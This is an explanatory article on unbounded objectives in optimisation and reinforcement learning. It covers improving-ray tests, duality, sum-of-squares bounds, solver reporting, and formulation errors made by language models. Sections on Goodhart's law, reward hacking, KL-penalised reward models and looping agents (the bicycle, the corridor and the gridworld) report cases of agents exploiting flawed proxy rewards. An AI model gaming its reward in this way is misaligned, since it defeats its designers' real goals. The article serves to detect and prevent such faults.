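# Unbounded Reward and Objective Regions: How Optimisers Exploit Them and How to Find Them in Advance

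## What it means for an objective to be unbounded

In mathematical optimisation and machine learning, an objective is the function that an optimiser tries to maximise. The optimiser may be an equation solver, a search procedure, or the algorithm that trains a neural network. An objective is unbounded if allowed choices can raise it above any number, usually because somebody left something out of the problem. Suppose a workshop uses a planning program to decide how many chairs to make. The buyer pays $3 a chair, and whoever wrote the plan forgot to include the cost of timber and set no limit on supplies or working hours. The profit from x chairs is then 3x dollars, and x can grow without limit. The program has no best answer to return, because making more chairs always increases the profit.

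Putting a price on the timber may not stop profit from being unbounded. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Fixing Improperly Working Models*, a textbook chapter on repairing linear programs (problems whose objective and constraints are all linear), describe a model that buys an input at $1 and turns it into a product worth $3. Each unit earns $2 no matter how many came before it, so profit rises without limit. GAMS's *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020), a newsletter article for users of the GAMS modelling language, works through nearly the same model and lists the likely omissions: revenue that falls as sales rise, costs that rise with volume, or a limit on quantity. Solver documentation such as FICO's *Unboundedness* lists coefficients with the wrong sign as another possible cause. Gass and Harris (2001), in the encyclopedia entry *Unbounded optimal solution*, go further and say that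 any real problem whose model is unbounded "must have an incorrect formulation".

### Four situations that share a name

Strictly, "unbounded" describes only an objective with no upper limit, like the workshop's profit. Such an objective can still grow slowly. The natural logarithm of x eventually exceeds every number, but x has to pass 10^43 before log x reaches 100, and an optimiser that stops when its gains get small would return a finite answer without warning. A finite answer can also come from an unlucky starting point. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, which states its problems as minimisation, gives the example x³ − 3x. The function is lower at x = 1 than at any point nearby, yet it falls without limit as x goes to minus infinity. One can catch this by looking for an improving ray, a direction in which one can move forever without breaking a constraint while the objective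 keeps getting better.

Some objectives have an upper limit that no choice reaches. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of minimising 1/x over positive x, where the infimum is 0 but no x attains it. The equivalent maximisation problem has the score −1/x, which stays below 0 but keeps rising as x grows. The x an optimiser returns therefore depends on when it stops, and may be absurdly large. Some reference works also call this case "unbounded". An improving-ray test that requires the score to grow without limit would miss it, so one needs to check whether a maximum exists. A continuous score has a maximum if, for some score already achieved, the choices that do at least as well form a closed and bounded set.

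Some objectives stay finite only because a modeller added an arbitrary cap. McCarl and Spreen add a constraint that production may not exceed 100,000 units to expose this fault, and the optimum becomes 100,000 units. A modeller who adds such a limit just to get rid of an error message gets an optimum that contains no information beyond the number they typed. If the limit came from a warehouse with room for only 100,000 chairs, it would be part of the problem. A modeller can tell the two cases apart by checking where the number came from, then changing it to see whether the answer follows.

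The hardest case is an objective that reaches a finite maximum without an artificial cap, but reaches it where the score no longer tracks the goal. McCarl and Spreen deliberately put an error in a farm model by entering a yield of 1,000 pounds of pork per hog, where a later version has 150, which they call reasonable. Because land is limited, the problem has a proper optimum, and the solver reports success. At that optimum, the farm sells 3.6 million pounds of pork, and corn is worth $24 a bushel inside the model, although the farm sells it for $2.50. A solution like this, which scores best but which the designer would reject, is called a degenerate optimum here (linear programming uses "degenerate" in an unrelated, narrower sense).

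People loosely call all of these unbounded, which causes some problems because the tests for them have little in common. A missing limit, an unattained limit and an arbitrary cap are facts about the written problem, and someone patient enough could establish them from the formula and the constraints. Whether a finite maximum is in the wrong place also depends on the goal, which nobody managed to write down, so studying the formula alone can't reveal that the maximum is misplaced.

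### Rewards that add up over time

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The sum of these rewards may have no last term, so the question of limits arises again. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Its reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it.

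The return is the total that the rewards add up to. In a game of chess the sum has a last term and causes no trouble. The can robot never finishes. With a charged battery it can wait forever, and if waiting brings in any cans at all on average, its expected total goes to infinity. So does the total from a sensible routine of searching and recharging, which brings in more. The sum has no limit and, worse, it cannot rank the two policies. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) names the two usual remedies: assume that the rewards have a finite sum, or discount them. Discounting multiplies each later reward by a factor g (most papers write γ) once more than the one before:

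G = r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …, with g at least 0 and below 1.

Most of reinforcement learning uses the expected value of G as its objective. If no single reward exceeds R, then G is at most R times S, where S = 1 + g + g² + …. Multiplying S by g removes its first term, so gS = S − 1, and S = 1/(1 − g). The return therefore cannot exceed R/(1 − g). *Accelerated Policy Gradient* (2023) contains this argument as a one-line proof for rewards between 0 and R, and *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the version for rewards between −R and R. The cap is 100R at g = 0.99, 1,000R at g = 0.999, and 10,000R at g = 0.9999.

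How reassuring this cap is depends on why g was chosen. Sometimes g has a meaning, such as the chance that the task survives another step. Often engineers choose it because training runs well with it, and then R/(1 − g) is much like the 100,000 chairs. A policy that collects R at every step forever earns exactly the cap. At g = 0.999, collecting 1 per step forever is worth 1,000, more than finishing the job at once for a single reward of 900. Rescaling the return doesn't change which policy ranks higher. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) multiplies the whole return by 1 − g, which brings it back into the range of a single reward for any g but keeps every policy's rank.

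The cap also depends on R being finite. R is always finite in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, but a reward proportional to money, speed or a count of objects may have no largest value. If the reward doubles at each step and g is 0.9, each discounted term is 1.8 times the previous one, so the sum diverges. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that with unbounded rewards the sum may diverge and the best action is no longer straightforward to define. A bounded reward can still be worthless as a guide. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* caps the total at 1 but points out that an agent in complete control of its rewards could give itself the constant maximum.

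### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy is an objective used in place of the designer's real goal because that goal is hard to write down or measure. The chapter on MDPs warns against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since the program might find a way to take them and still lose the game. A chess game has a small, fixed number of pieces, so this proxy is tightly bounded.

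The general observation is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made it about monetary policy in 1975. As Goodhart (2006) puts it, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, credit Keith Hoskin with rewording it and Marilyn Strathern with making that version popular.

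As a law it is too strong, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's mathematics shows where. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is now the goal and ξ the error, and they model optimisation as keeping only cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. Four things can happen:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
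- Weak: the goal stays stuck below its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

An unbounded proxy does no harm if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. For example, if the two are independent and the goal has variance 4 and the error variance 1, the goal rises by about 0.8 for each unit of proxy, however high the proxy goes. In the example of the strong effect, the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and large errors tend to come with small values of the goal. Both results are limited because raising a threshold selects from a fixed distribution, whereas training can produce behaviour that the original distribution hardly contained.

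In reinforcement learning, the law's effect is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as optimising an imperfect proxy and getting poor performance on the true reward. Under its formal definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. Laidlaw and colleagues find this too strict to be useful, since almost every realistic proxy counts as hackable. They also want to exclude functions that nobody would call a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward, even though maximising them gives bad results. They therefore start from a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.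 In their traffic simulator, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly the way people do. This definition is practical because it sets a threshold that experimenters can measure, at least when they have access to the true reward.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theory mostly compares an agent with the best possible one, even though an agent that falls short of the best may still be better than no agent. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, roughly the world with the benefits of past human effort undone. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but the result is catastrophic only to the degree that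 it approaches the orthogonal value. These reference points are useful for unbounded objectives because the size of the proxy score doesn't indicate where the true outcome lies relative to them.

### Learned rewards and the KL penalty

Many objectives now come out of training themselves. A reward model is a network that scores outputs, usually after fitting to human choices between pairs of answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, describe the common recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry formula:

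P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so it sets neither a zero point nor a maximum for them. If people always prefer A, the fit keeps improving as the gap widens and becomes perfect only when the gap is infinite. The procedure that produces the objective therefore has an unattained limit too.

Developers then train a language model, the policy π, to earn high scores while staying near its starting version π₀. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), a sum over possible outputs y, and maximise the expected score minus β times the divergence. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical. If the trained policy always gives one answer that the starting policy gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is log 1,000, about 6.9. For an answer given once in a million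 times it is about 13.8, so choosing an output a thousand times rarer only doubles the divergence. Whether the penalty keeps the policy near π₀ therefore depends on how quickly scores become rarer as they get higher, and so on whether their distribution has a heavy tail.

### Finding the fault in advance

To find a fault "in advance" means to find it before an optimiser has run, using the objective, the constraints and whatever one knows about the environment. Most work on detecting reward hacking starts later. Wang and colleagues sort the methods into monitoring during training, safeguards while the model is in use, and audits afterwards. Checking before a run is an older habit in operations research. McCarl and Spreen mark which of their checks a modeller can make before the first solve, and these are only structural checks on the model and rescaling of its units. Their method of adding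 a huge artificial bound requires running the solver, so it does not find faults in advance in this sense, but it is acceptable when a run takes seconds and has no effect on the world.

The early start matters because later signs can mislead. Skalse and colleagues point to training runs in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses, while the proxy keeps rising. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress.

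The evidence about unbounded objectives varies in strength. A proof covers every policy or input that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of, but it is only as useful as those assumptions are realistic. A training experiment that adds or removes a bound and holds everything else fixed can show that the bound made the difference, but only in that environment and with that amount of optimisation. An audit tests a particular reward function, for instance by taking the candidate with the highest learned score from a pool and checking it against the true evaluation. If that candidate does badly, the reward function has a fault, but a good result proves much less because a stronger optimiser may reach candidates that were never in the pool. Case reports from games, simulators and design software show that a failure can happen, and often how, but they can't be used to estimate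 its frequency because people write up the striking cases.

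## Testing a written optimisation problem for missing bounds

For a linear program, a modeller can find out before solving it whether a bound is missing. Write the problem as

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0,

where x lists the quantities to choose, c gives their value per unit, and each row of A, with its entry in b, sets one limit. If at least one x meets the constraints, the problem is unbounded exactly when some direction d satisfies

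d ≥ 0, Ad ≤ 0 and c·d > 0.

Such a d is an improving ray. Suppose a workshop makes x chairs at a profit of $3 each and y stools at $2 each, and its customers buy at most four more chairs than stools. The problem is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x − y ≤ 4 and x, y ≥ 0. The direction (1, 1) means making one more chair and one more stool. This adds $5 and leaves x − y unchanged, so the workshop can repeat it forever.

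A ray makes the problem unbounded because it can be added to any allowed plan. If x is an allowed plan, adding t copies of d gives A(x + td) = Ax + tAd, which is still at most b, and raises the plan's value by t times c·d. The starting plan makes no difference, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare state this for the whole recession cone, the set of directions in which one can travel forever. The numbers in b make no difference either. If the workshop tightened its limit from four extra chairs to none, (1, 1) would still gain $5 a step. So tightening existing limits never makes an unbounded linear program bounded, and the modeller has to add a constraint or change a coefficient.

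The other half of the proof uses a second linear program, the dual, which *CSC 445/545 Notes 3.1*, a university handout, sets out in this same form. The dual assigns a price u ≥ 0 to each limit so that the charges on one unit of each product at least cover its profit, or Aᵀu ≥ c. Every allowed plan then satisfies c·x ≤ u·Ax ≤ u·b, so u·b is an upper bound on profit. Farkas's lemma, a classical result, guarantees that either such a price list or an improving ray exists, but not both. A feasible problem is therefore unbounded exactly when its dual is infeasible. The workshop has only one limit, so it has one price u. Covering the profit on a chair requires u ≥ 3. A stool loosens the limit instead of using it up, so covering its profit requires −u ≥ 2. No price satisfies both conditions, so the dual is infeasible.

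Searching for d is itself a linear program. Any positive multiple of a ray is also a ray, so we can limit the size of d and maximise c·d subject to Ad ≤ 0, d ≥ 0 and d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ 1. This problem always has a maximum, because d = 0 is allowed and no entry of d can exceed 1. The original problem has an improving ray exactly when this maximum is positive, and the solution d is then such a ray. For the workshop, the solution is d = (½, ½) with a gain of 2.5, which is the highest profit per piece of furniture that the workshop can sustain as it increases production without limit. Versions of the same test apply to loops in sequential problems and to the linear pieces of a neural network.

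The ray test shows that a problem is unbounded only if some plan obeys all the rules. If a clerk added the rule x − y ≥ 5, no plan could obey both rules, yet (1, 1) would still pass the test. An infeasible dual therefore means the problem is either unbounded or impossible, and the modeller has to check separately which it is.

### Real limits, arbitrary caps and penalties

Suppose the modeller remembers that there is wood for only ten pieces and adds x + y ≤ 10. Moving in the direction (1, 1) eventually breaks this limit, and the best plan becomes seven chairs and three stools, worth $27. The dual now has a solution, with a price of 0.5 on the first limit and 2.5 on the wood. Adding 0.5 times x − y ≤ 4 to 2.5 times x + y ≤ 10 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 27, so anyone can check the bound by hand.

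If the modeller forgets the wood limit and only adds y ≤ 1,000,000, the ray also disappears. The solver reports an optimal solution of 1,000,004 chairs and 1,000,000 stools, with a profit of $5,000,012. For a cap of K stools, the profit is 5K + 12, so doubling the cap to 2,000,000 raises it to $10,000,012. With the wood limit in place, the same change to the cap would leave the profit at $27. The slope of 5 is the gain along the old ray. Solvers print it as the dual price of the cap constraint, so a modeller can look for it without a second run. A genuine limit may also have a positive dual price, so the modeller still has to check where the cap came from.

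Another way to expose a cap is to set an absurd target and check whether any solution reaches it. *A version of the simplex method for solving linear systems of inequalities* (Ubi and Ubi, 2023) replaces the objective with a target that the solution has to reach. In one example the maximum is 625, so targets of 500 and 600 have solutions and 700 has none. In the workshop, the target could be a profit of $1 million. No plan can reach it with the wood limit in place, but many can if the only limit is the cap on stools, and the owner would know at once that something is wrong. Unlike the ray test, this check requires somebody to know what counts as absurd.

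Modellers often replace a firm limit with a penalty. Suppose the workshop can buy extra wood at w dollars for each piece beyond ten. Once a plan uses ten pieces, each further step along (1, 1) earns $5 and needs two extra pieces, for a net gain of 5 − 2w dollars. The problem therefore stays unbounded for every w below 2.5. At w = 2.4 the gain is only 20 cents a step, so a trial run that stopped early might look harmless. At exactly 2.5 the profit cannot exceed $27, but (8, 4), (9, 5) and every later plan on the ray earn that same $27, so the solver could return any of them. Above 2.5, the best plan is (7, 3) again.

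The threshold equals the dual price of wood, 2.5, which the search for a ray also found. In a linear model, a penalty enforces a limit only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking the limit, which the dual price measures. A quadratic penalty, w times the square of the excess, eventually exceeds any linear gain, so the problem is bounded for every positive w. The answer can still be useless, though. At w = 0.001, the best plan exceeds the wood supply by 1,250 pieces, and the ray test does not flag it.

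### Beyond linear problems

The literature on nonlinear problems mostly minimises, so here a missing bound lets the objective fall without limit. If the objective is a convex quadratic, ½xᵀQx + c·x, and the constraints are linear, the test hardly changes. Besides staying inside the constraints, d must satisfy Qd = 0 and c·d < 0. Qd = 0 means that the objective does not curve upwards along d, since any upward curve would eventually outweigh a linear fall. *Convex quadratic sets and the complexity of mixed integer convex quadratic programming* (2023) proves a version of this that also covers problems where some variables must be whole numbers.

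Without convexity, whether the objective is unbounded along a direction can depend on the starting point. Consider maximising xy with x between 0 and 1 and y ≥ 0. From x = 0, raising y leaves the objective at 0, while from x = 1, each unit increase in y adds 1. *Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming in Polynomial Time* (2026) restates a criterion due to Eaves that covers this case. A quadratic falls without limit over linear constraints if and only if some allowed direction has negative curvature, or has zero curvature and a downward slope from some allowed point. Checking this can be hard because it requires searching over directions and starting points together. *Curvature batching for integer and mixed-integer quadratic programming* (2026) notes that the decision is NP-complete even when the quadratic part has rank 3, which roughly means that it curves in only three independent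 directions. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can then settle every case in time polynomial in the problem's size.

For polynomials of higher degree, checking along straight lines is not enough to show that a function is bounded below. For example, (y − x²)² − x eventually rises along every straight line, because the x⁴ term dominates when x changes and the y² term dominates on vertical lines. But on the parabola y = x² the value is −x, which falls without limit as x increases. Someone who tested a million random directions from a million starting points, and followed each far enough, would wrongly conclude that the function is bounded below.

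Nguyen and Vu (2025), in *Deciding lower-boundedness of polynomials*, quote the mathematician Naum Shor's remark that checking whether a polynomial is bounded below is "far from trivial". A polynomial p is bounded below if there is a number t such that p(x) − t is positive for every x. Algorithms that eliminate "there is" and "for every" from such statements can always decide whether p is bounded below, but the running time of the standard one grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Nguyen and Vu instead follow the points where a level set of p touches a sphere around a chosen centre, as the radius goes to infinity. These include the point on each sphere where p is lowest, so p is bounded below unless its value at some of these points goes to minus infinity. Their algorithm picks the centre at random and reduces the question to counting the roots of a polynomial in one variable.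 It outperformed the elimination method on small, dense polynomials.

No method for testing whether an objective is bounded will be fast in every case unless P = NP. The simplest example is quartic forms, which are polynomials in which every term has degree 4. Doubling all the variables multiplies a quartic form by 16, so if it is negative anywhere, repeated doubling makes it as negative as one likes. It is therefore bounded below exactly when it is never negative. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) reviews the proofs that deciding whether a quartic form is ever negative is NP-hard.

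These results concern the worst case. When the constraints are linear, a quick check can sometimes rule out an unbounded objective. Ahmadi and Zhang (2018), in *On the Complexity of Testing Attainment of the Optimal Value*, point out that minimising and maximising each variable in turn shows whether the allowed region itself is bounded. This takes two linear programs per variable. If the region is bounded, no continuous objective can be unbounded on it. The check is stricter than necessary, since many sound problems have unbounded regions.

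### A minimum that no point reaches

An unattained limit like that of 1/x can be harder to see when there are several variables. The standard example is minimising x² + (1 − xy)². Both terms are squares, so the value is never below 0. It can't equal 0 either, because x would have to be 0 while xy was 1. But at x = 0.1, y = 10 the value is 0.01, and at x = 0.001, y = 1,000 it is one millionth. A minimiser that follows the curve xy = 1 towards x = 0 keeps improving while y grows without limit.

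The function doesn't approach 0 along any straight ray. If x changes along the ray, x² eventually grows without limit. If only y changes, the second term grows without limit, except on the line x = 0, where the function's value stays at 1. The gradient vanishes only at (0, 0), where the value is also 1, so looking for such points doesn't help either. Nie, Demmel and Sturmfels use the function in *Minimizing Polynomials via Sum of Squares over the Gradient Ideal* to show that their method, which searches among points where the gradient vanishes, needs the minimum to exist. Applied here, it would return 1, although the function takes values near 0.

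A linear program cannot fail in this way: if its optimal value is finite, some point attains it. Ahmadi and Zhang record that the same holds for quadratic and cubic objectives with linear constraints, and prove that in every other case, by degree, telling whether a polynomial problem attains its optimum is NP-hard. Their proof glues the runaway function to a logic puzzle. They build a polynomial s that reaches 0 only at solutions of the puzzle, and combine the two as

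λ²·s + (1 − λ)²·(y² + (yz − 1)²).

If the puzzle has a solution, setting λ = 1 gives a true minimum of 0. If it has none, the expression can still approach 0 by setting λ = 0 and letting z run to infinity, but it never arrives. So anyone who could quickly tell whether the minimum exists could quickly solve the puzzle. (This version has degree 6, and they then reduce it to 4.)

Numerical methods can sometimes spot the problem in a particular case. The method in *Homogenization for polynomial optimization with unbounded sets* (2021) adds a variable that turns points at infinity into ordinary points on a sphere. On x² + (1 − xy)², it returns a value of about 10⁻⁸ and four minimisers at infinity, which alert the modeller to the problem.

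### Proving a bound with sums of squares

For a polynomial p, a sum-of-squares certificate is a counterpart of the dual price list. If p − γ is a sum of squares of polynomials for some constant γ, then p is at least γ everywhere, because squares are never negative. To check the proof, a reader only has to multiply out the squares and compare coefficients.

Finding the squares is often practical. If the vector z lists the products of variables up to half the degree of p, the task is to find a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that p − γ = zᵀQz. This is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem for which good solvers exist, and it can also search for the largest γ. The solvers return floating-point numbers, which need some care before they count as a proof. The lower bound of 10⁻⁸ above came from a method of this family, and it is not a valid bound because it is slightly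 greater than the true infimum of 0.

An exact certificate for a lower bound does not prove that any point attains it. The expression x² + (1 − xy)² is a sum of squares, which certifies the exact bound γ = 0, but its value approaches 0 only as |y| grows without limit. To rule this out, one must also show that low values occur only in a bounded region. Ahmadi and Zhang give sum-of-squares conditions for this. For x⁴ + y², they obtain a short identity proving that every point with value at most γ lies within a distance √(γ² + 2) of the origin.

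Failing to find a sum-of-squares certificate does not prove that an objective is unbounded. The Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares. Adding or subtracting a constant does not help, because the squares that could contribute to the x²y² term cannot give it the required coefficient of −3. A direct sum-of-squares search would therefore find no lower bound, even though the function's minimum is 0. *Disjunctive Sum of Squares* (2026) proves that the polynomial is non-negative by using two identities instead of one. Other methods multiply it by further polynomials, which raises the degree. *Certificates for nonnegativity of multivariate integer polynomials under perturbations* (2025) concludes that sums of squares cannot be both a universal and an efficient method of proof.

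### What solvers report

A linear solver that detects unboundedness returns a status code and, on request, the ray. *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (Ge, Huangfu and colleagues, 2022), the manual of a commercial solver, lists a primal ray among the information a user can retrieve, along with the dual Farkas certificate, its counterpart for problems with no feasible solution. The ray is more useful than the status code because, in a model with thousands of variables, its nonzero entries show which activities can grow together without limit. *finding extreme rays in cplex* (2010), a blog post for users of another solver, explains the most informative kind, extreme rays, which are not mixtures of other allowed directions. The workshop has two extreme rays, (1, 1) and (0, 1), each a separate way of making unlimited money.

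A solver sometimes returns only the status "infeasible or unbounded" when its preprocessing has found the dual infeasible and stopped. Solving again with the objective set to zero shows which it is, because the solve will then fail only if the problem is infeasible.

Solvers for very large problems approximate the ray. *PDHCG-II* (2026) describes a solver for convex quadratic programs that tracks how far a candidate direction is from satisfying the linear conditions and Qd = 0. It treats a small combined error as a sign of unboundedness, which makes a nearly flat direction hard to distinguish from an exactly flat one. In the workshop example with a quadratic penalty, a tiny w makes the problem mathematically bounded, but a solver with ordinary tolerances might report it as unbounded.

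Software has to represent "no limit" by some number, commonly 10²⁰ or 10³⁰, and treats any bound at least that large as absent. It treats smaller bounds as real, even implausibly large ones. If a modelling layer fills in 10⁹ wherever the user left a limit blank, the solver never receives an unbounded problem, so it can't report one. Much larger defaults also make the arithmetic inaccurate. At y = 10¹⁷, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16 apart, so y + 4 rounds back to y and the workshop's only limit becomes meaningless. *Hidden Convexity via Symmetric Displacement Covers* (2026), which gives an algorithm for quadratic problems in whole numbers, rightly tests for unboundedness before restricting the search to a box, and calls the box "not a substitute for testing unboundedness".

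### Omissions in models that language models write

Language models now translate plain descriptions of a problem into formulas and solver code, and they can leave out terms or limits in the process. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these translations go wrong. The study used 484 problems from five public benchmarks, and six operations-research experts cross-checked a correct formulation and program for each. Thirteen language models each attempted every problem, and experts labelled the errors in the resulting 6,292 attempts.

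About a third of the attempts contained an error. The experts found a wrong objective in 92 attempts (1.5%) and wrong or missing constraints in 571 (9%). Mistakes in the variables were the most common, with 1,126, and in 675 attempts the code did not match the formulas. The rates varied a lot between models. ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model fine-tuned for this task, got constraints wrong in 34% of its attempts, compared with 3% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The study left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.4, because they would have made too few errors on such easy problems, so the figures are weak evidence of how current frontier models perform.

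A correct optimal value was weak evidence of a correct model. Across the panel, 4,788 attempts reached the right value, but 580 of them (12%) still contained an error. The share ranged from 1% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31% for ORLM. This can happen when an omitted cost is zero in the test data, or when a missing limit would not have changed the answer. With other data, the same omission could change the plan or leave it unbounded.

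Li and colleagues also built a detector, OptArgus, in which several language-model agents check the objective, variables, constraints and code separately. They compared it with a single agent that checked everything in one pass. OptArgus raised no false alarm on 85% of the 484 correct models, compared with 48% for the single agent. They then planted one known error in each of 1,266 models. OptArgus's first guess named the exact type of error 40% of the time, and the single agent's did so 34% of the time. On the 6,292 real attempts, OptArgus had an F1 score (1 is perfect, and both missed errors and false alarms lower it) of 0.54 for objectives and 0.58 for constraints, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for the single agent. OptArgus still makes too many mistakes to replace a human reviewer, though it can help one.

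The study doesn't count how many of the errors made a problem unbounded, since the labels on the real attempts give only the four broad categories. Its catalogue of errors suggests that many would not. In one example, a staffing model leaves out the cost of dismissing workers, so the plan may involve dismissing and rehiring them repeatedly. The number of workers can still have a firm limit, in which case there is no improving ray. In another, a safety stock requirement is written as a penalty that is too small, so the cheapest plan lets a chemical tank run below its safe level. Inventory cannot fall below zero, so this model can be bounded as well.

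Comparing the formulas with the original description, as OptArgus tries to do, can catch such errors, but only if the description mentions the missing item. A ray test or a certificate checks only the problem as written. Suppose every chair in the workshop also needs $2 of varnish that nobody wrote down. The model with the wood limit passes every test in this section, and its dual prices prove that no plan earns more than $27. After paying for varnish, the workshop earns $13 from the model's plan of seven chairs and three stools, when it could have earned $20 from ten stools and no chairs.

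## Rewards that can be collected in a loop

In a sequential problem, the total reward can be unbounded even if each reward is small. This happens if some sequence of actions returns the agent to where it started with a little more reward than before. The agent can repeat the sequence forever, much as a workshop can follow an improving ray indefinitely.

In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). If the goal is far away, each lap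 of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back. The agent loses no reward on the way back, so each lap earns as much as 60 metres of real progress.

Parr's university course slides, *Shaping* (2024), describe the same trap in robot soccer. A robot rewarded for reaching the ball as well as for scoring may "vibrate" next to the ball, touching it again and again, and never try to score.

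### A corridor with a profitable loop

Klassen's slides illustrate the fault with a corridor of four squares and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step between squares gives a reward of −1, and the step from the fourth square into the goal gives 100. An agent that walks straight from the leftmost square to the goal earns 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every rightward step between squares, so that each earns 2 instead of −1. Walking straight to the goal now earns 106. But a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 1 = 1 and returns the agent to where it was, so it can collect unlimited reward by pacing back and forth.

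With a discount factor g, pacing from the first square is worth 2 − g + 2g² − g³ + …. Each lap is worth g² times the previous lap, so the sum is (2 − g)/(1 − g²). Walking to the goal is worth 2 + 2g + 2g² + 100g³.

| Discount factor g | Pacing forever | Walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 51 | 103 |
| 0.995 | 101 | 104 |
| 0.999 | 501 | 106 |
| 1 (no discounting) | no limit | 106 |

At g = 0.99 the best policy still walks to the goal, so a designer who trained an agent with this reward might conclude that the bonus was sound. Just above 0.995, pacing becomes better than walking to the goal. An engineer who later raised g to 0.999, perhaps to make the agent plan further ahead, would therefore make pacing the best policy without changing the reward. The cap of R/(1 − g) on the return holds in every discounted row, but it doesn't prevent this because the loop's value is below the cap.

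A time limit keeps the total finite but doesn't remove the fault. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and there is no discounting, the agent can pace for 996 steps and walk to the goal in the last four, which earns 498 + 106 = 604. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, warns that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A bonus the agent can collect only once cannot build up like this, though it may still change which route the agent prefers.

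Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the flaw in the bicycle's reward with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Their agent saw only a small area around itself and had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only gap in a wall or a line of lava. It earned up to 1 for reaching the goal. In one condition, it also earned a bonus for every step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task in 3 million steps, and the trained agents looped in almost every test episode.

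Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns a bonus of at most 0.118. At g = 0.99, repeating this loop forever is worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Over an episode of 324 steps, the bonuses would total about 6.4. The agents collected between 11.0 and 11.5, so they must have found better loops, probably ones with fewer turns. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same distances but also penalised moving away, in the form derived in the next part, the agents learned in 17 of 20 runs.

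### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance a measure of how close it is to the goal. For a step from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = g·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, this is the change in potential. Suppose the four squares of the corridor have potentials −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal has 0. A step to the right still adds 3 to the reward, but a step to the left now subtracts 3. The two cancel, so a lap gives a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. The bonuses cancel on any cycle because an agent that returns to its starting state has lost as much potential as it gained.

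With discounting, the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T add up to

[gΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + g[gΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = g^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If Φ is bounded, g^T·Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, so the total bonus on every infinite path from s₀ is −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged and the optimal policies optimal. According to Klassen's slides, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds even if the designer doesn't know them.

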